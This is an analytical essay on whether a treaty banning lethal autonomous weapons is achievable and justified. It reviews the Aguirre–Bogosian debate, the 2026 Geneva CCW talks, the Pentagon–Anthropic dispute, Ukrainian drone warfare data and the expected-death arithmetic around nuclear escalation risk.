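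A requirement for human control would change almost nothing if a token operator could satisfy it. The LessWrong commenter who worried about goodwill imagined someone in an office who presses "confirm" every time, without deeply understanding the choices the system is making. Aguirre replied only in general terms, saying that the problem was hard but that experts FLI had brought together had come up with many good ideas.

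Human control, as FLI and the Red Cross use the term, requires a person to understand enough to be responsible for the decision, so someone who presses the button without that understanding would not qualify. But nobody can inspect a person's understanding. The Red Cross also wants limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it is used. These limits look more promising because investigators could compare them with what the weapon did, regardless of who pressed the button.

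### Campaigning before there is a text

The same commenter argued that FLI should have written a workable proposal before campaigning, and expected the campaign to do net harm until one existed. Oliver Habryka suspected that no good proposal existed. He reasoned that laws have to be simple and withstand people who look for loopholes, so a subject this complicated might have no useful law. He also listed possible harms outside weapons, including slower economic growth, abuse by autocratic governments and less trust between scientists and policymakers. He thought treaties had the same weakness as domestic laws, because both must work between parties that do not trust each other.

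Aguirre accepted that people should ask for specific policies and judge them, but he maintained that the alternative to a policy is always another policy. For example, he thought that social media, which looks unregulated, owed its present form to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law. He also argued that a treaty makes more policies possible, since a country has much less reason to give up a weapon of mass destruction when its rivals have promised nothing. He thought that doing without an agreement could end extremely badly, while a well-structured one would have mild downsides at worst.

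The last step assumes that governments can produce a well-structured agreement, which is exactly what Habryka doubted. The complaint about order is somewhat weaker than it was in 2020, because FLI and the Red Cross have both since published what they want a treaty to prohibit and regulate. Governments had years in Geneva to turn such ideas into a text.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

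On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the text, an expert report, "heavily watered-down". Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of what followed.

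Support for a treaty looked broad that autumn. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and no state can veto them. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules.

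The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, NPR reported. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Many more would have accepted a slower schedule. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

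Because every state had a veto, the majority had to keep weakening its own proposal. Løvold followed the changes:

| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
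| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. States adopted the last version, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

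Like Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats in a Politico report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France asked for a "hybrid document", and Germany for an "international instrument", although both had joined the October call for a mandate.

Amnesty named only four governments that refused negotiations in 2018. The longer list, which includes Turkey, where the Kargu is made, fits Bogosian's prediction that resistance would grow as the weapons became more useful. But the two lists come from different sources, and some governments may have disliked the idea all along without having to say so.

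The conference is strong evidence against the idea that a treaty was achievable. Nearly a hundred states wanted one, but the military powers, whose coordination interested Aguirre, resisted. The conference is weaker evidence against his comparison, because a treaty on autonomous weapons could still be the easiest one available, though that would be a bad sign for governing AGI. The one counterexample is the statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear launch, but that was not a treaty.

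The adopted text also gives Habryka some support. After more than a decade of talks, governments that do not trust one another agreed on a sentence so general that it is unclear what it will require.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public fight over autonomous weapons in 2026 was inside the United States. In late February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts that the company refused. It insisted that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March it sued the Pentagon, according to Futurism's *You're Gonna Be Unpopular*.

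Aguirre had expected resistance to come from companies with something to sell, and was glad there were so few. In this case, a company with a contract to lose asked for a limit, and the government opposed the limit. Aguirre may therefore have been right that commercial interests are weak, at least for this firm, without that making a treaty any easier. A company's conditions also can't replace a treaty, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier that doesn't impose them.

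American opinion mostly supported limits on AI. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,976 adults surveyed thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as autonomous weapons. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 75% of respondents to a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The American delegation in Geneva still asked for five more years of talks.

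Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. This is what Aguirre meant when he told Habryka that militaries would have some policy whatever FLI did. But he had also counted on there being no interest group of this kind, and once a command has officers, a budget and suppliers, a ban would take away something people already have.

Autonomous weapons are not so widespread that a ban would come too late. According to ABC News, activists say drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely.

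### A treaty without the major powers

The Future of Life Institute has given up on the Geneva forum. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard". Løvold likewise concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. They could negotiate through the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. The 98 states that wanted a binding instrument would be enough to start, but it is less clear how many would sign, especially among allies of the United States.

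Such a treaty could define the weapons, stop its members from making or exporting them, and stigmatize them. Aguirre and Bogosian had already disagreed about stigma. Bogosian thought that turning public opinion in English-speaking countries against the weapons before any agreement amounted to unilaterally giving them up. He added that a country that wants to bargain must be willing to build what it hopes to ban. Aguirre found this "a very strange argument", because states can hardly agree to renounce something until they think it is wrong. He also thought that a country should refuse to act unethically even if others do, although an agreement would be far better.

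States with dangerous neighbours may side with Bogosian. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. If they joined a drone treaty without Russia, they would take a similar risk, and Nicholas's worry about weakened signatories would apply to them.

A treaty among only willing states would be a poor precedent for AGI by Aguirre's own standards, because he wanted rivals to practise restraining one another and those rivals would not be in it. Such a treaty would train diplomats and might establish a principle about what people may delegate to machines, but it would not be evidence that rivals can avoid a race. An AGI treaty on the same pattern could leave out the countries whose companies build the most capable AI.

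## Whether the weapons are dangerous enough to justify a treaty on their own

A treaty on autonomous weapons could be worth having even if nobody learned anything from it about governing AGI. States have reason enough to limit the weapons if they can kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb or make nuclear war much more likely. Aguirre believed that slaughterbots could kill on that scale, and that the added risk of nuclear war came mainly from machines that fight other machines, so the two claims need different evidence.

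### Mass killing without an army

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill a great many others with very little support. With guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths grows roughly in line with the number of people fighting. He rejects physical destruction as the test because chemical and biological weapons destroy little apart from living things. He also rejects the requirement that the weapon be indiscriminate, because a biological weapon that attacked only people with certain genes would surely still count.

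In 2017, a commenter raised a similar worry under the first of Kyle Bogosian's two sceptical essays on the EA Forum, saying that autonomous weapons could become the cheapest form of terrorism within a decade. Bogosian answered that you can already kill someone for a quarter, the price of a bullet. The commenter replied that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons would reduce.

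Aguirre compared the cost of killing with slaughterbots and with nuclear weapons. He thought mass production could plausibly bring the cost of a slaughterbot drone down to $100. If half of them succeeded, each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled that to cover delivery, for a total of $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. He cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. By these figures, slaughterbots would kill about as cheaply as nuclear weapons and cost far less to develop. He also expected people to be more willing to use them, since they can spare bystanders and leave buildings intact.

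All three of his inputs were guesses about near-future technology, and Bogosian doubted that the attack they described would work. He wrote that $100 drones had a range of only about 100 metres, and that consumer drones able to fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. He argued that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and that the rest would take shelter once the alarm spread. The drones would soon run out of power, and defenders could use their own drones or cheaper barriers. An order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines would also be a major industrial project, well beyond the means of a terrorist group.

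Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He thought it assumed that attackers would hardly improve while defenders protected every vulnerable place, and that even if it was right, countermeasures and fear would be a heavy burden on society. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defences too. Aguirre agreed that smaller states posed a far greater risk than rogue groups of attacks with more than a thousand casualties, but he pointed out that states' weapons can reach such groups, as when Syria passed arms to Hezbollah. Bogosian found it unrealistic that a military would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists.

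### What drones have done in Ukraine

Neither man had much data in 2020. The war in Ukraine has since produced a lot, but most of it is about drones with human pilots and comes from one side.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told Reuters that eliminating one Russian soldier had cost about $918 on average over the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry's figure for June 2026 was $3,032. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000* describes this as the cost of killing a soldier, but the article gives it as the cost of hitting one, who may survive.

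Founders Pledge compared a figure of about $1,000 with Aguirre's $400 and concluded that Ukraine's drones were "almost there". By the ministry's figure, they still cost more than seven times Aguirre's amount. *Scaling to autonomous war drones*, in the newsletter TechLetters, puts the material cost at around $1,650 in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. Extending that trend would bring it to between $270 and $400 by 2030, but the newsletter calls this an aggressive scenario because Russia will respond with countermeasures such as jamming, netting and dispersal.

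Drone warfare has reached a scale beyond anything Bogosian seems to have had in mind. Ma (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia’s casualties and economic costs* that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year and that thousands of defence companies have been founded there since 2022. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October 2026 that drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Rushton (2026) adds in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that drones accounted for about 70% of the 46,230 Russians whom Ukraine counted as killed or irrecoverably wounded in September. The zone in which drones make movement deadly now reaches 20 kilometres.

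Bogosian's point about range is therefore much less convincing now, although he was right that range costs money. His point about shelter is still somewhat stronger. Soldiers who know that drones are targeting them still die in enormous numbers, but they have to hold and take ground, whereas civilians could stay indoors. The casualties also built up over months along a whole front. Aguirre imagined 100,000 deaths from a single decision, and nobody has done anything like that with drones.

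His assumption that half the drones succeed looks optimistic too. At the 2026 rate, Ukrainian drones hit roughly 360,000 soldiers a year. If Ukraine makes even two million drones a year, that is more than five drones for every soldier hit. Many of those drones scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles and refineries, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they don't support his assumption either.

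The drones also fall short of Aguirre's definition. Brovdi's forces make up 2.5% of the Ukrainian military and account for about a third of Russian losses, so they need far fewer people per casualty than the rest of the military. But they still depend on pilots, supply lines and an industry. Autonomy would remove the need for many of the pilots, which would bring the weapons closer to what Aguirre feared, but they would still need factories. For now the danger of mass killing comes from states that can afford such an industry, and Ukraine has shown that a state doesn't have to be a great power to build one.

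The attacks forecast outside war are grim but much smaller in scale. Founders Pledge once cited a forecast on Metaculus, the site Aguirre helped create, about whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, and none happened. Forecasters there now give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

### How machines could escalate a conflict

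Armies want to know what their own weapons will do, but Aguirre thought this was already difficult with autonomous weapons, because an AI system can face situations in battle unlike any in its training data. It gets harder when the weapons fight one another. An enemy who can predict a weapon's behavior can exploit it, so each side has a reason to let its weapons vary what they do. Their owners then can't predict them either. Each side also gains by reacting faster, so an army that slowed its weapons to give people time to reconsider would be at a disadvantage. Aguirre expected this to lead to fights that nobody could foresee and that moved too fast for anyone to intervene.

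In the LessWrong thread he asked whether designers could reconcile control with the need to be unexploitable, or whether the two were in "hopeless tension". A commenter replied that in computer security the two go together. Unexpected behaviour is a bug, and very often gives an attacker a way in. Engineers do use randomness, but within limits they understand. For example, they pick a secret key at random but don't randomise the program that uses it.

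A weapon could similarly vary its movements unpredictably while following fixed rules about when it may fire. That makes Aguirre's dilemma less severe than he thought. But a losing army might loosen the rules, and fixed rules don't slow anything down.

Other researchers share the worry. Aguirre cited a dissertation by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, which concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons was likely to undermine stability because of unintended lethal engagements. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025) also lists unanticipated escalation among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. No war is known to have begun this way, so the argument still rests on reasoning about incentives.

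The most dangerous uses of military AI may not involve autonomous weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) identifies AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk, and warns that commanders might rely on AI recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Founders Pledge suggests that its prediction of catastrophically fast battlefield decisions may already have come true in the American campaign against Iran. Aguirre excluded AI that only advises people, so the treaty he described would not address much of this danger.

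### Fewer dead soldiers

Bogosian thought that machines might make a crisis easier to contain. Money can compensate a government for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines would be less politically charged. He accepted that machines react faster and could start a fight sooner. But he denied that a lower threshold for conflict meant more harm overall, since the extra conflicts might be small.

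In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone had remote pilots, but the politics would presumably have been the same if it had flown itself.

The same political effect could make governments more willing to attack. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that a country that replaces soldiers with machines would lose fewer of its own people in an offensive war, and so its government would face less political opposition to starting one. Bogosian had anticipated this argument and replied that it would apply equally to body armour and medics, which nobody wants to ban. He also noted that remotely controlled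 vehicles would have the same effect, so banning only autonomy would not restore the old deterrent.

Bogosian started from an estimate that half of the people who die in wars are civilians. If machines replaced every soldier and nothing else changed, each war would kill half as many people, and wars would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. In his 2017 essay he thought the overall effect could be good or bad, and that it would be better in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions. In his second, longer essay he conceded escalation problems would probably get worse on balance, though he thought the lower political stakes made this less worrying.

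In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, the newsletter reviewer Nicholas suggested that leaders might be more reluctant to fight if autonomous weapons could reach them. In today's wars, soldiers bear most of the risk, while the people who declare war are often safe. Rivals might even deter each other, as nuclear powers do, if they could reliably tell who had attacked and retaliate selectively.

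Aguirre, by contrast, thought autonomous weapons would be harder to trace to their source, and that this was one reason states would use them more freely. Without attribution, the deterrence Nicholas described fails, and a frightened leader might hit the wrong country. Bogosian asked whether ambiguity would not also delay retaliation, and how weapons that seem safe to their users could still cause dangerous escalation. On the second question, users can misjudge the risk. A government may launch an attack because it looks deniable and low-risk, and then find that the victim blames it and retaliates.

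### The expected deaths

Aguirre argued that saving soldiers could not make up for even a small rise in the risk of nuclear war. His comparison uses four quantities:

- *N* is the number of soldiers who would die in a war between human armies, and whom machines would save.
- *M* is the number of people a nuclear war would kill.
- *P*<sub>n</sub> is the probability of nuclear war if humans do the fighting.
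- *P*<sub>y</sub> is the probability of nuclear war if machines do it.

With human soldiers, the expected number of deaths is *N* + *P*<sub>n</sub>*M*. With machines it is *P*<sub>y</sub>*M*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra deaths that the machines cause:

(*P*<sub>y</sub> − *P*<sub>n</sub>)*M* − *N*

Aguirre's essay has (*P*<sub>y</sub> − *P*<sub>n</sub>)(*M* − *N*) instead, a mistake that a commenter pointed out. The mistake matters in principle because, in his version, any rise in the risk counts against the machines, however many soldiers they save. In the corrected version, the machines save lives on balance unless the risk rises by more than *N*/*M*.

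Aguirre put *N* at tens of thousands at most. Bogosian used a larger number that covers all wars over thirty years, which fits better with estimates of nuclear risk that also cover a few decades. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. Aguirre took *M* to be between 1 and 7 billion, and the risk of nuclear war to be between 0.5% and 20%. The table gives the rise in risk that would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved in Bogosian's estimate.

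| Deaths in a nuclear war (*M*) | Risk with human soldiers (*P*<sub>n</sub>) | Rise that cancels the gain, in percentage points | The same rise, relative to *P*<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 10% | 0.016 | 0.16% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 0.065 | 13% |

With the middling numbers in the first row, even a very small rise in the risk would cost more lives than Bogosian thought automation might save. Aguirre supposed a relative rise of 10%, which would take the risk from 10% to 11% and cost 40 million lives in expectation, about sixty times Bogosian's figure. With the numbers in the second row, the same relative rise would cost 500,000 lives, slightly fewer than automation might save.

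But Aguirre assumed the 10% rather than estimating it. Bogosian thought it was too pessimistic, though he accepted that the risk of escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than the direct effects he had been counting. He also noted that a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities. If such a war killed 100 million people and the initial risk was 10%, the risk would have to rise by 6.5% to cancel the gain.

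The same arithmetic applies if autonomous weapons make nuclear war less likely. If Bogosian and Nicholas are right about how leaders respond, and the weapons lower the risk of nuclear war by a fraction of a per cent, that would save more lives than all the soldiers in the calculation. Unless the change in risk is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on whether the weapons make nuclear war more or less likely, and neither man had a way to measure that.

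The number of lives saved is also uncertain. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that drones help keep its soldiers alive, but the same drones kill thousands of Russians every month. Armies that add machines without withdrawing their infantry may lose more people than before. *N* would then be negative, and the weapons would lose the main benefit claimed for them.

Counting deaths in war also leaves out what the weapons might do in peacetime. An EA Forum commenter worried that the weapons could keep autocrats in power without popular support, and thought a lasting global dictatorship might be about as likely as some better-known existential catastrophes. Bogosian came to think that control of the weapons in a domestic power struggle was a more important and more neglected issue than accidents. A treaty about how armies fight each other might do little to address either concern.

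### Dangerous weapons and the choice of remedy

Founders Pledge agrees with Aguirre about much of the danger but not about what to do. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls the weapons a "threat multiplier" that could contribute to great-power war, nuclear war and unsafe AGI. Its main concerns are faster decisions, people trusting machines too much, and accidents in systems too complex to understand. It advises donors to study those risks and to concentrate on the states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two governments. Ruhl (2022) gives the same advice in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, preferring work with key stakeholders to multilateralism.

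The report recommends confidence-building measures over a legally binding ban. These measures make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without requiring anyone to disarm. For example, two navies might agree to warn each other before testing autonomous ships. Confidence-building measures would do almost nothing to stop a state that wanted to use slaughterbots for mass killing, which supports Aguirre's low opinion of lesser measures. They are better suited to preventing accidental escalation, because neither side wants it and each has a reason to keep its promises.

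The risk of nuclear escalation is mainly between the nuclear powers, and the United States and Russia resisted binding rules in Geneva. A treaty they refused to join could still restrict the trade in slaughterbots, but it would hardly change the chance that their own autonomous weapons start a war.
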